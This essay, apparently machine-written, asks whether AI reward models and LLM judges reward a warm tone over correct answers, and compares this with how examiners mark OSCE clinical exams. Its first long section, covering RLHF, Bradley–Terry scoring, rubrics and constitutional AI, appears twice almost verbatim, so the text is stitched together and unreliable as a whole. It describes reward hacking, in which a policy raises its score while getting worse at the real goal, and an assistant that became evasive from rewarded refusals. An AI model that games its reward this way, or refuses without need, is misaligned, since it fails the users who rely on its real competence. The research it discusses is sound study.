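# Do AI critics reward emotional tone over competence at the task?

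## How a critic's verdict becomes training, and four questions about tone

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in stages. During the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Developers then train it to be an assistant. In much of this later training, the model produces answers, a person or an AI model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that it produces answers like the high-scoring ones more often. People once did most of the scoring, but AI models now do a large share of it, mainly because they are cheaper. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the price of one human preference judgement at a dollar or more, and one from a strong AI model at less than a cent.

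An AI critic is an AI model whose scores, choices or written comments on another model's output are used to evaluate or train that model. The model being trained is called the policy. Some people suspect that critics reward a pleasant tone whether or not the answer is good, and that training therefore makes the policy nicer but no more capable.

### A warm answer and a right one

Suppose someone with a sore back takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and asks whether ibuprofen is safe. A warm answer might be, "Oh no, a sore back is miserable, I'm so sorry! Ibuprofen is fine with warfarin, so take some and rest." A curt answer might be, "No. Ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding. Use paracetamol, and ask your pharmacist about the dose." Only the second answer is correct, and the first is dangerous to follow.

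The two answers differ in affective tone, which is the emotional manner of an answer, such as warmth, cheer, sympathy or anger. They also differ in task competence, which is how well an answer does its job by a standard that does not depend on tone, such as whether a diagnosis is correct, a fact is true or code works. Otherwise they are much alike. They are about equally long, written in plain prose, and confident in how they sound.

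Researchers often group tone with length, layout and confidence under the word "style". Lambert treats format separately, illustrating style with a blunt and a supportive reply to someone panicking about a presentation, and format with a bare sentence about sleep and a long answer full of headings and lists. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) uses "style" as a single criterion and describes one high-scoring model's answers as verbose, didactic and blandly polite, which combines length, a lecturing manner and tone. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a catalogue of biases in AI judges, lists a bias towards emotional expression separately from biases towards long answers and appeals to authority. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tests length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering a user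 at the expense of the truth) one at a time. However, its sample sycophantic answer both agrees with the user and gushes, so a critic that favours it might be responding to either.

Length needs special care because a longer answer is sometimes better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five AI judges on pairs in which one answer contained padding. On a scale where positive numbers mean a preference for the longer answer, Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. When the longer answer was more complete, all five judges picked it between 88 and 100 per cent of the time. Expressing sympathy makes an answer longer, so a study that doesn't control for length can easily attribute an effect of length to warmth.

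### From a verdict to a changed model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It usually starts with a model that has already learned to answer questions by imitating good examples. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these picks to train a reward model, which scores any answer with a single number. They typically build the reward model by replacing the last layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs the score.

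The link between picks and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out as follows. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being picked. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 per cent chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the picks in the data as probable as possible.

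The annotators' choices are recorded without their reasons. In the simplest version Liu and colleagues describe, an answer's score is a weighted sum of features of its text, and fitting the weights amounts to a regression on the differences in features between chosen and rejected answers. So if the chosen answers tend to be warmer, warmth can get a positive weight. This can happen even if every annotator chose on accuracy alone, provided the accurate answers in the data happened to be warm and the reward model could detect warmth more easily than accuracy.

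In reinforcement learning, the policy then generates answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each one. The algorithm slightly adjusts the policy's parameters to make the words in above-average answers more probable and those in below-average answers less probable. This cycle repeats, often thousands of times. The score usually applies to the whole answer, so if the warm warfarin answer scores well, "I'm so sorry" and "fine with warfarin" both become more likely, regardless of which phrase raised the score.

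Left alone, this process would push the policy into whatever odd corner of language the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With the penalty in place, the best possible policy has a neat form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}$$

Here π_ref is the starting model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. If two answers start out equally likely and one scores a point higher, the higher-scoring answer ends up about 7 times as likely as the other with τ at 0.5, and about 55 times as likely with τ at 0.25. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the arithmetic shows how a mild preference in a critic can become a strong tendency in a policy.

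Besides reward models, critics include LLM judges, which are general-purpose language models prompted to score or compare answers. Lambert reprints a well-known judging prompt with instructions to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore length. It has no instruction about tone. Developers can train a reward model on a judge's choices instead of human ones. They can also use the judge's scores directly in reinforcement learning, without a reward model, and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) found that this gave better results.

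Developers can also give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for marking an answer. Shan and Shao's *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a verifier, often an LLM judge, decides how far the answer meets each criterion, and the weighted results add up to the reward. A rubric lets anyone read what earns points, but it can still reward manner. Lambert's example, for a request to suggest museum artefacts, requires exactly five items from different cultures and also "informative and engaging language". A small training run in *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts with about seven criteria each, and the judge's fees came to roughly 12 dollars. The average score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the training prompts to 0.825 in the third, then slipped. Answers to held-out prompts became a third shorter,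 so training on an AI judge's marks does not always make answers longer.

Finally, a critic can write comments. The policy, or a copy of it, uses them to revise its answer, and developers train on the revision. This method doesn't require a score.

### AI feedback in place of human feedback

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works like RLHF, except that an AI model gives the verdicts instead of people. The AI company Anthropic introduced an early form, called constitutional AI, in the paper *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The "constitution" was a list of around ten principles in ordinary English.

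Training began with an assistant that tried to be helpful but had not been trained to avoid harm. The researchers gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, then had it criticise each answer against a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it accordingly, repeating this several times. They then trained a model to imitate the final revisions. In the second stage, an AI model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, then applied reinforcement learning as in RLHF. The AI judgements covered only harmlessness, and the reward model also learned from human judgements of helpfulness.

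One motive for the project came from earlier work by the same group, in which crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests and the resulting assistant became evasive. Human raters' tastes also turn into a model's habits. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* found that AI and human feedback gave comparable results on summarisation and on helpful and harmless dialogue. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, and AI preference data the reverse. I think this difference matters a good deal for tone.

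## How a critic's verdict becomes training, and four questions about tone

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next word across a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then train them further to act as assistants. In much of this later training, the model produces answers, a person or an AI model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. People once did most of the scoring, but AI models now do a large share of it, mainly because they are cheaper. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the price of one preference judgement at a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from a strong AI model.

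An AI critic is any AI model whose scores, choices or written comments on another model's output are used to evaluate or train that model. The model being trained is called the policy. One suspicion about critics is that they give higher scores for a pleasant tone whether or not the answer is good, so training would make the policy nicer but no more capable.

### A warm answer and a right one

Suppose someone taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back. A warm but dangerous answer would be, "Oh no, a sore back is miserable, I'm so sorry! Ibuprofen is fine with warfarin, so take some and rest." A curt but correct answer would be, "No. Ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding. Use paracetamol, and ask your pharmacist about the dose."

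The two answers differ in affective tone, which is the emotional manner of an answer, such as warmth, cheer, sympathy or anger. They also differ in task competence, which is how well an answer does its job by a standard that does not depend on manner, such as whether a diagnosis is correct, a fact is true or code works. They are otherwise similar, as both are written in plain, confident prose of about the same length.

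That matters because researchers often group tone with length, layout and confidence under the word "style". Lambert separates tone from format, illustrating tone with a blunt and a supportive reply to someone panicking about a presentation, and format with a bare sentence about sleep and a long answer full of headings and lists. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) instead uses "style" as a single criterion, and describes one high-scoring model's answers as verbose, didactic and blandly polite, which combines length, a lecturing manner and tone. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a catalogue of biases in AI judges, lists a bias towards emotional expression separately from biases towards long answers and towards appeals to authority. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tests length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy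 (agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of the truth) one at a time. But its sample sycophantic answer both agrees with the user and gushes, so a critic that favours it might be responding to either.

Length needs special care because a longer answer is sometimes better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five AI judges on pairs in which one answer contained padding. On a scale where positive numbers mean a preference for the longer answer, Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. When the longer answer was more complete, all five judges picked it between 88 and 100 per cent of the time. Expressing sympathy makes an answer longer, so a study that ignores length can easily attribute an effect of length to warmth.

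### From a verdict to a changed model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It usually starts with a model that has already learned to answer questions by imitating good examples. People then pick the better answer from each pair of answers to the same prompt, and developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single numerical score. They typically build the reward model by replacing the last layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs the score.

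The link between picks and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out in a survey for statisticians. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If two answers score equally, each has a 50 per cent chance of being picked. An answer that leads by one point has a 73 per cent chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88 per cent chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the picks in the data as probable as possible.

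The picks come without reasons. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, the score is a weighted sum of the text's features, and fitting the weights amounts to a regression on the differences in features between the chosen and rejected answers. So if the chosen answers tend to be warmer, warmth can get a positive weight. This can happen even if every annotator chose on accuracy alone, as long as the accurate answers in the data happened to be warm and the reward model could detect warmth more easily than accuracy.

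Reinforcement learning then uses the scores to train the policy. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each one. The algorithm slightly adjusts the policy's parameters to make the words in above-average answers more probable and the words in below-average answers less probable. This cycle repeats, often thousands of times. The score usually applies to the whole answer, so if the warm warfarin answer scores well, "I'm so sorry" and "fine with warfarin" both become more likely, regardless of which phrase raised the score.

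Left alone, this process can push the policy towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With the penalty in place, the best possible policy has a neat form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}$$

Here π_ref is the starting model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. If two answers start out equally likely and one scores a point higher, then at the optimum the higher-scoring answer is about 7 times as likely as the other when τ is 0.5, and about 55 times as likely when τ is 0.25. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the calculation shows how a critic's mild preference can become a strong tendency in the policy.

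Besides reward models, critics include LLM judges, which are general-purpose language models prompted to score or compare answers. Lambert reprints a well-known judging prompt that lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider. It includes an instruction to ignore length but none about tone. Developers can train a reward model on a judge's choices instead of human ones. They can also use the judge's scores directly in reinforcement learning, and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) found that skipping the reward model in this way gave better results.

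Developers can also give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for marking an answer. In the usual arrangement, as described in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026), a verifier, often an LLM judge, marks the answer on each criterion, and the weighted marks add up to the reward. Anyone can read what earns points, but a rubric can also reward manner. Lambert's example, for a request to suggest museum artefacts, requires exactly five items and "informative and engaging language". *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small training run that used 402 prompts with about seven criteria each and cost roughly 12 dollars in judge's fees. The average score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the training prompts to 0.825 in the third, then slipped. Answers to held-out prompts became a third shorter, so training on an AI judge's marks does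 not always make answers longer.

Finally, a critic can write comments. The policy uses them to revise its answer, and developers can train on the revision without needing a score.

### AI feedback in place of human feedback

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works like RLHF, except that the verdicts come from an AI model instead of people. Its early form was constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues developed at Anthropic and described in *Constitutional AI* (2022). The "constitution" was a list of around ten principles in ordinary English.

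The researchers began with an assistant that had learned to be helpful but not to avoid harm. They gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, then had it criticise each answer against a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it, repeating this several times. They then trained a model to imitate the final revisions. In the second stage, an AI model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and then used reinforcement learning, as in RLHF. The AI judgements covered only harmlessness, and the reward model also learned from human judgements of helpfulness.

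One motive for the project was that crowdworkers in the group's earlier work had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, which made the assistant evasive. So human raters' preferences shape a model's behaviour too. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* found that human and AI feedback gave comparable results on summarisation and on helpful and harmless dialogue. They may still fail in different ways. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. More data tends to average out noise, but not a slight preference for warmth that is repeated on every pair.

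### Four questions

Whether AI critics reward tone over competence is really four questions:

1. Does tone move the score when the content stays fixed?
2. How much weight does manner carry in the overall verdict?
3. Does training on the verdict change tone more than skill?
4. Does skill fall as a result?

The two warfarin answers differ in correctness as well as tone, so they cannot show whether tone affects the score. A critic that picks the warm one may be rewarding sympathy, or it may have the pharmacology wrong. Separating the two requires writing the missing versions, one warm and right and one curt and wrong, and comparing answers that share the same content. Researchers do this in bulk by having a language model rewrite answers, but the model may change other things too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) took a film review full of typos and asked a model to change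 only whether it began with a vowel. The reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6 because the model had also fixed the typos. A second rewrite, which restored the opening vowel, also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the vowel made no difference. On real reward models, comparing only average scores overstated the effect of length and understated the effect of positive or negative sentiment.

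Even if a careful experiment of this sort found that warmth adds 0.2 points, it would show little about how much warmth matters to the verdict. If correct drug advice is worth 3 points, warmth could decide between two equally correct answers but could not lift a dangerous answer above a correct one. To measure warmth's weight, an experimenter has to set manner against content, or compare the overall mark with marks for separate qualities. Feuer and colleagues did both. Across four LLM judges, the overall mark had a correlation of 0.999 with the mark for style and 0.881 with the mark for correctness. However, each judge gave both the overall and the separate marks, so a halo effect, in which an impression of one quality influences the marks for another, could explain much of that pattern. They also damaged one model's answers on purpose. Making the answers obnoxious and sarcastic lowered the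 model's score by 96 per cent, while changing one important fact in each answer lowered it by 13 per cent. These changes were unequal in size, since the sarcasm could run through the whole answer and the error affected a single fact. A penalty for rudeness also doesn't prove that judges reward warmth.

Neither kind of evidence settles what training does, because reinforcement learning works only on differences among the answers a policy produces. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy extremely slowly if it gives that policy's likely answers nearly equal scores. The same reward model can work well for one policy and badly for another. If a policy already gets the warfarin question right every time, correctness cannot separate its answers, and a tiny bonus for warmth may be the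 only thing left to learn from. Even a large bonus for warmth does nothing if the policy's answers are all equally warm. Reber and colleagues concede that it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivities carry over to a model trained on it. To find out, an experiment has to train a policy and measure its tone and skill before and after, without relying on the critic that trained it.

A policy could become much warmer with no change in accuracy, and its users might be glad of it. Harm to skill is a separate finding and a form of reward hacking, which means raising the score that training optimises while the quality it stands for stays the same or falls. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, where optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true goal leads to poor performance on the true goal. Under the definition in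 *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a policy is reward hacking if it ends up worse on the true goal than the policy it started from. In one example, self-driving cars that optimise average traffic speed learn to block motorway on-ramps, which keeps the motorway fast but leaves everyone on the ramps at a standstill.

To detect a fall in skill, researchers need to run the same competence test at several points in training, since quality often rises for a while before it drops. To attribute the fall to tone, they also need a comparison policy whose critic does not reward tone. Many results lack this comparison. For example, Lambert quotes the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, who reported that preference training improved human preference ratings but lowered benchmark scores. That result does not show whether warmth, length or something else caused the drop.

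## Clinical examiners and the marking of manner and content

Medical schools had to mark manner and content together long before AI critics existed. A doctor needs to find out what is wrong and then explain it to someone who may be frightened, and an examiner has a few minutes to judge both. Many marking sheets have separate marks for communication, clinical work and overall performance. Researchers can therefore estimate how closely the overall mark correlates with manner, which is hard to do when the only record is a choice between two chatbot answers.

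### How an OSCE works

The standard test is the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which Harden introduced in 1975. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* (Chong, Taylor and colleagues, 2017) reviews the research on how examiners mark it. Candidates rotate through short tasks called stations. A student might explain a cancer diagnosis to a simulated patient (a person trained to play the role) at one station and fill in a prescribing chart at the next. An examiner at each station marks the student against a scheme the school set in advance. All candidates face the same tasks and each meets several examiners, which should reduce the role of luck. The format is so well established that AMIE, a medical dialogue system trained with its own critic, went through a trial modelled on it.

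Examiners mark in two main ways. They can use a checklist, ticking each item the student completed, such as "asked about allergies". They can also give one overall, or global, rating for the whole performance, often on a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). Many schools use both, or ask examiners to rate a few broad areas.

The marking sheet itself gives manner some weight. Chong, Taylor and colleagues (2018), in *Examiner seniority and experience are associated with bias when scoring communication*, analysed an OSCE at the University of New South Wales in which examiners graded nine criteria at each station. Four were general communication skills, three were communication skills in taking a medical history, and two were physical examination skills. A fail was worth 3 marks out of 10, a borderline pass 5, a clear pass 7 and a distinction 9. A student could earn a large share of the marks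 by communicating well, even with an unbiased examiner. An AI judge's rubric that awards points for engaging language works in the same way.

### Halo effects and real links between manner and medicine

The halo effect is a bias that Chong and colleagues define as an assessor's failure to distinguish independent aspects of a candidate's behaviour. A good first impression or one strong quality, such as communication, can cause it. The marks for different items then end up more similar than the candidate's performance on those items.

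Good manner and good medicine may go together, however, so similar marks for the two do not prove a halo effect. Chen, Xuan and colleagues note in *The impact of empathy on medical students* (2024), a review of 38 studies, that patients who feel a doctor cares are more likely to describe their symptoms fully. A fuller description makes the diagnosis easier. Conscientious students may also practise both skills. Even an examiner who judged each skill perfectly would then give the same students high marks for both.

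A little algebra shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. Let C be a candidate's true clinical skill and W their true warmth, each scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of ρ between them. Suppose the examiner's mark for clinical skill is

$$M = C + hW + e$$

where h is the size of the halo and e is random error. The covariance between the mark and the candidate's warmth is then

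$$\operatorname{Cov}(M, W) = \rho + h$$

A covariance of 0.4 could come from a real link of 0.4 with no halo, a halo of 0.4 with no real link, or any mixture that adds up to 0.4.

Having one examiner mark warmth and another mark clinical skill solves only part of the problem. It stops one examiner's personal liking for a candidate from raising both marks, but a charming candidate may charm both examiners, in which case the covariance is still ρ + h. To isolate h, researchers need either a measure of clinical skill that charm cannot affect or an experiment that changes warmth while keeping content the same.

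A student's charm has little effect on the marking of a written paper. In the studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed, students' empathy was unrelated to their academic performance but was associated with clinical competence, particularly communication. In one of these studies, students' clinical marks rose with the empathy that observers saw in them, but not with the empathy the students reported in themselves. A halo effect would produce this pattern. The same pattern would appear if empathy helps only when it shows in what a student does and written papers test something other than bedside skill.

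### Strict examiners, lenient examiners and tired ones

Marks also depend on who is marking, even without a halo effect. Researchers call strict examiners hawks and lenient ones doves. Some estimates in Chong and colleagues' review attribute up to 29 per cent of the variation in scores to examiners' strictness, and one study put the figure as high as 45 per cent. In that study, removing the effect of strictness from the communication scores in a six-station OSCE changed the results of 11 per cent of candidates from pass to fail or from fail to pass.

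Smaller effects also influence marks. Examiners who have just seen several good performances give a borderline candidate lower marks than examiners who have just seen poor ones, and are largely unaware of doing so. In one study, the first students of the day scored 3.27 per cent more than the last, and the researchers predicted that two of the students who failed would have passed in the morning. Examiners are also more generous to students they know. An examiner's gender, ethnic background and country of training together explained only 0.2 per cent of the variation in one analysis.

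The review has no comparable figure for halo, which is hard to separate from a real correlation. Halo may nevertheless matter more than strictness for AI critics, because a reward model learns from comparisons. A judge who takes two marks off every answer still ranks the answers in the same order, but a halo can change the order because it always favours the warmer answer.

Marks for manner may depend more on the examiner than marks for content do, but the evidence is thin. At New South Wales, where 237 examiners marked 517 students, junior doctors gave higher average marks than senior doctors for general communication (7.47 against 7.31) and for communication in history-taking (7.37 against 7.19). For physical examination the averages were 7.16 and 7.09, and that difference was not statistically significant. Chong and colleagues suggest that physical examination has an agreed correct method,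 which leaves less room for interpretation. But the confidence interval for the physical examination gap runs from −0.08 to 0.22, so the true gap could be as large as those for communication. All of these gaps are also small compared with the two marks that separate one grade from the next.

### What drives the overall mark

Wright, McKendree and colleagues (2014), in *Examiner and simulated patient ratings of empathy*, added empathy ratings to the final examinations of 133 students at Hull York Medical School in England. The students went through six OSCE stations of seven minutes each. Two tested procedures, inserting a cannula and completing a prescribing chart. The other four tested how students dealt with people when explaining a cancer diagnosis, responding to concerns about a colleague's conduct, planning a discharge from hospital and assessing the risk of suicide. At those four stations,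 the examiner and the simulated patient separately rated the student's empathy from 1 to 5, which gave each student a total between 8 and 40. The ratings did not count towards the result. Each student also saw four real patients for 30 minutes each, while pairs of examiners watched but did not rate empathy.

Students received penalty points for unsatisfactory grades, so a negative correlation between empathy ratings and penalty points means that students with higher empathy ratings did better. The correlation was −0.54 at the four stations about dealing with people. For the two procedures it was 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. For the long cases with real patients it was −0.38, or −0.29 without one student who had an exceptional number of penalty points. The 39 students who had to return for a second day because of poor results had an average empathy total of 27.2, compared with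 30.2 for the other 94, a large difference by the usual standards.

The figure of −0.54 is hard to interpret. The examiner at each station gave both the grade and one of the two empathy ratings, so a halo could have inflated it. A student who breaks the news of cancer without empathy has also done that task badly and deserves a low grade. The long cases are more informative because different examiners marked them, which rules out one examiner's liking for a student as the cause. A warm student could still have made a good impression on everyone, and one of the five areas those examiners marked was the student's relationship with the patient. The link is also modest. Squaring −0.29 gives about 0.08, so empathy accounts for roughly 8 per cent of the variation in students' ranking on the long cases.

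The result for the procedures counts against the simplest halo explanation, that examiners like warm students and give them higher marks for everything. Wright and colleagues take it as evidence that a high empathy rating is more than a sign of a generally good student. But neither procedure involved a patient or a colleague, so students had little chance to show the warmth that might have influenced an examiner.

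A smaller study, *Significance of experts' overall ratings for medical student competence* (Troncon, 2006), correlated examiners' overall ratings with parts of their checklists. Thirty-six fourth-year students at a medical school of the University of São Paulo took a 15-station examination in digestive diseases. At four stations, they took a history from a simulated patient, for example a man with heartburn or a mother whose child had chronic diarrhoea. An experienced physician filled in a checklist of 10 to 14 items, four of them about communication, and also rated the overall performance from 1 to 5. The overall rating had a correlation of 0.31 with communication, 0.26 with completeness of questioning, and 0.07 with the two to four most important questions in each case.

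The correlations suggest that the physicians cared more about manner than about whether the student asked the questions that mattered, which would fit the suspicion about AI critics, but the evidence is too weak to establish this. With 36 students, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.02 to 0.58 for communication and from −0.27 to 0.39 for key questions, so the two overlap a great deal. The students also differed little on the key questions. Every student scored at least 75 per cent, and the standard deviation was 4.7 points, compared with 7.2 for communication. If nearly everyone asks the right questions, those questions can't explain why some students get higher ratings, however much examiners value them. Likewise, correctness can't explain differences in a critic's scores when all of a policy's answers are correct. Troncon concluded that the matter was still open.

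The most substantial of the three studies suggests the opposite. *In the minds of OSCE examiners* (Chahine, Holmes and Kowalewski, 2016) analysed data from 204 candidates who sat an examination in Nova Scotia, Canada, between 2010 and 2014. The candidates were doctors who had trained abroad and wanted to practise there. In most years there were 12 stations of 12 minutes each. At every station, a practising physician marked competencies such as history-taking, communication and diagnosis from 1 to 6, and simulated patients added marks for communication and spoken English. Each performance also received an overall mark, which was judged separately rather than averaged from the others, so the researchers could estimate how much each competency contributed to it.

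They sorted 2,415 overall marks into four categories (poor, borderline, satisfactory and very good) and fitted an ordinal logistic model to estimate how the odds of landing in a lower category change when the mark for one competency rises by a point and the others stay the same. Only four competencies had a significant effect. Their coefficients are negative because higher marks make a lower category less likely. For a typical candidate, the model gives a 38 per cent chance of a satisfactory or very good result at a station, and the last column below shows how one extra point changes that chance.

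| One extra point for | Coefficient | Fall in the odds of a lower category | Chance of satisfactory or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation and management | −0.92 | 60% | 61% |
| Counselling | −0.50 | 39% | 50% |
| Communication | −0.28 | 24% | 45% |
| Professional behaviour | −0.26 | 23% | 44% |

Investigation and management means gathering the evidence, reaching a conclusion and deciding what to do about it. One extra point for investigation and management helped a candidate more than three extra points for communication. Communication marks also varied less between candidates, so a typical difference in investigation and management mattered more than four times as much as a typical difference in communication. Marks for diagnosis correlated so closely with those for investigation and management that the researchers kept only one of the two in the model.

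Chahine and colleagues also showed four examiners videos of themselves at work, stopping every two minutes to ask what they had been thinking. The examiners attended to communication and professional behaviour first. One said that greetings, eye contact and rapport come before "the meat of the substance". If they saw no problem there, they moved on to the history. About halfway through the station, they began to sort candidates by who had worked out what was wrong and started to deal with it. One complained about a candidate who examined everything in the hope of finding something, when doctors in practice see a patient every five or ten minutes.

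The examiners noticed manner early, but it affected the overall mark much less than clinical work did. These results are strong evidence against the common claim that examiners put warmth first. Bad communication may have lowered marks more than good communication raised them, since the interviewed examiners moved on once communication seemed adequate.

The study can't rule out a halo effect, because the same examiner marked both manner and content. Charming candidates may have got higher marks for investigation and management, and the statistical model would then have attributed the effect of charm to those marks. But the communication mark was one of the weakest of the four predictors of the overall mark. If charm drove the overall mark, it should have been one of the strongest, since it measures charm more directly than the management mark does.

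Counselling is harder to classify, because it takes both correct advice and tact. If all of it counts as manner, along with communication and professional behaviour, the three coefficients add up to 1.04, slightly more than the 0.92 for investigation and management. But that total overstates the weight of warmth, because communication also includes clarity. One examiner criticised a candidate's communication for medical jargon that a patient who worked in a diner would not have understood, and a cold but plain-spoken doctor would have avoided that criticism.

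The Nova Scotia examination tested whether doctors were ready to practise, so its examiners had good reason to care most about diagnosis and treatment. The Hull York stations where empathy mattered most were about cancer, suicide and a colleague's conduct. The two studies suggest that examiners give manner more weight in some tasks than in others. To do the same, an AI critic would have to recognise whether the kindness in an answer is part of doing the task well.

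### Simulated patients as markers

Simulated patients experience a student's manner directly, so they might reward it more than an observer would. Wollney, Vasquez and colleagues (2023), in *Are evaluations in simulated medical encounters reliable among rater types?*, compared the two kinds of marker at the University of Florida. At one station, 93 interns (doctors near the end of their first year after medical school) used a telephone interpreter to give instructions to a Spanish-speaking patient leaving hospital after an infection. The simulated patients filled in a 30-item form immediately afterwards. Two observers trained in healthcare communication later completed the same form from video recordings.

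The simulated patients marked more generously than the observers. In the full results, they scored higher on 21 of the 22 items with a significant difference (the abstract says 20 of 21). The widest gaps were on factual items, although the abstract lists empathy and nonverbal communication among the most divergent. Patients credited 67 per cent of the interns with telling them to keep using a nicotine patch, while the observers credited 16 per cent. For advice not to start smoking again, the figures were 72 and 24 per cent. Patients also gave higher average scores for understanding the patient's emotions (0.80 against 0.67, where 1 is full credit) and for courtesy and respect (0.95 against 0.72). The observers gave higher marks for eye contact, and the two groups did not differ significantly on body language or careful listening.

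A halo effect could explain the generous marks for facts, if patients assumed that a pleasant intern had covered everything. Poor memory could explain them equally well. The patients had to play a part, react to whatever the intern said and then recall 30 details within a few minutes, while the observers had a recording. If a halo effect was the cause, the interns with the best marks for courtesy should also have got the most undeserved credit for facts, but Wollney and colleagues do not report whether they did. Only four people played the patient and her companion, so the result may also reflect the habits of a few individuals.

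At Hull York, where both markers watched the student live, simulated patients showed no sign of marking more generously than examiners. They gave an average of 3.64 out of 5 for empathy, and examiners gave 3.69. Agreement between the two groups was 0.645 on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranging from 0.50 for the suicide risk station to 0.75 for the conversation about a colleague. Earlier studies cited by Wollney and colleagues are also mixed, and in one of them observers were more lenient. So experiencing a student's warm manner directly does not reliably make people mark more leniently.

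### Checklists and overall ratings

Research on clinical examinations only partly supports the idea that a checklist reduces any effect of a candidate's manner on the examiner's overall impression. Developers who give an AI judge a rubric hope for a similar benefit, since a judge that has to decide whether an answer mentions bleeding should be less swayed by the answer's tone.

Regehr, MacRae and colleagues (1998), in *Comparing the psychometric properties of checklists and global rating scales*, tested 53 surgeons in training on simulated operations, using bench models at eight stations. At each station, one qualified surgeon filled in a checklist and then gave an overall rating, while another gave only an overall rating. On a measure of how consistent scores were from station to station, with a maximum of 1, checklists reached 0.79, overall ratings after a checklist 0.89, and overall ratings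 alone 0.85.

Consistency by itself proves little, because candidates with a confident manner bring it to every station. But the overall ratings were also more closely related to skill than the checklist scores were. Checklist scores explained 58 per cent of the variation in candidates' years of training, and adding the same surgeon's overall rating raised the figure to 71 per cent. The pattern was similar when the researchers predicted independent evaluations of the finished operations. No patient was present, so warmth towards a patient can't explain the advantage. An expert's overall impression can evidently contain information about skill that a checklist misses.

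A year later, Hodges and colleagues reported in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (1999) that overall ratings reflected growing expertise but checklist scores did not. The usual explanation is that experienced doctors go straight to the questions that matter and lose checklist marks for everything they skip. If so, a checklist can reward thoroughness over skill. Rubrics for AI answers could have the same flaw, favouring a long answer that mentions everything over a short one that gets to the point.

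The finding became a doctrine in medical education, but Wood and Pugh (2019) point out that it rested mainly on a study with two psychiatry stations. Psychiatry is an awkward test for separating manner from content, because so much of the work is conversation. Wood and Pugh looked at 27 stations that internal medicine trainees had taken in their first four years. Checklist scores and overall ratings rose equally with training at 13 stations. The ratings rose while the checklist scores stayed flat at only one. The case for overall ratings is therefore weaker than the 1999 paper suggested, at least outside surgery and psychiatry.

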